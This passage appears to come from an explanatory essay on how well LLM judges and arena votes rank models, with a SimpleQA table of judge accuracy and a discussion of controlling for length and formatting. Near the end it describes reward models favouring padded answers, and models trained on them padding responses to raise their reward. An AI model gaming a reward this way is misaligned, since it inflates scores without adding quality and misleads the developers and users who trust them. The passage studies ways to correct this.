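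These results support leaving a ranking unadjusted only when the judge can often tell which answer is right. The table covers SimpleQA, where this condition is not met. It gives each judge's own accuracy on the benchmark and how many pairs its ranking put in the wrong order, a number calculated from the published correlations.

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong pairs out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
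| o3 | 59.3% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 12 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 23 |

The two gpt-oss models did fairly well as judges even though they could answer hardly any of the questions. The rankings from Gemma and Phi-4, which don't reason at length before answering, were not much better than chance. People who ask a chatbot something they don't know may be in a similar position to these judges.

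There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to an arena. The judges were all models asked about correctness, while arena visitors vote for whatever they like. The models being ranked ranged from tiny ones to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes a ranking easier to recover. Restoring the dropped models on GSM8K lowered the Kendall correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82. Also, nobody had trained the ranked models to win the comparisons.

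### Valid for what?

The unadjusted ranking is the natural target for a proxy meant to forecast arena votes, because those votes reflect voters' taste for length and formatting. An adjusted ranking could work better for a different audience, whose taste in formatting may differ. Compar:IA and LMArena agree slightly more after formatting control, which would fit that, though the changes could be due to chance.

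A ranking that measures capability has to agree with evidence that doesn't come from votes. So far, none of that evidence shows that controlling for length and formatting helps. The French rankings agreed slightly less with benchmarks after the adjustment, and the adjustment made little difference in *Correct Looks Better*. When questions have checkable answers, checking them is better than using a ranking, adjusted or not.

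A training target has a stricter requirement, because training changes the relation between presentation and quality. Longer answers may win votes today mainly because they contain more. Once a developer rewards length, padding may be the easiest way to increase the reward, and it adds length without the content that made longer answers better. A control can then be worthwhile even if it removes some real quality from today's scores. The control is also more necessary when reward models judge the answers than when people do, since the reward models chose the padded answers that people rejected.

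Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models instead of the scores they give. They took pairs from the original training data, made the rejected answer longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting it. The models then preferred padded answers 45% of the time, down from 60% and closer to the 34% among people, and their results on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement with people's choices fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which could be chance. The same training against lists, which people had liked, raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%, which could also be chance.
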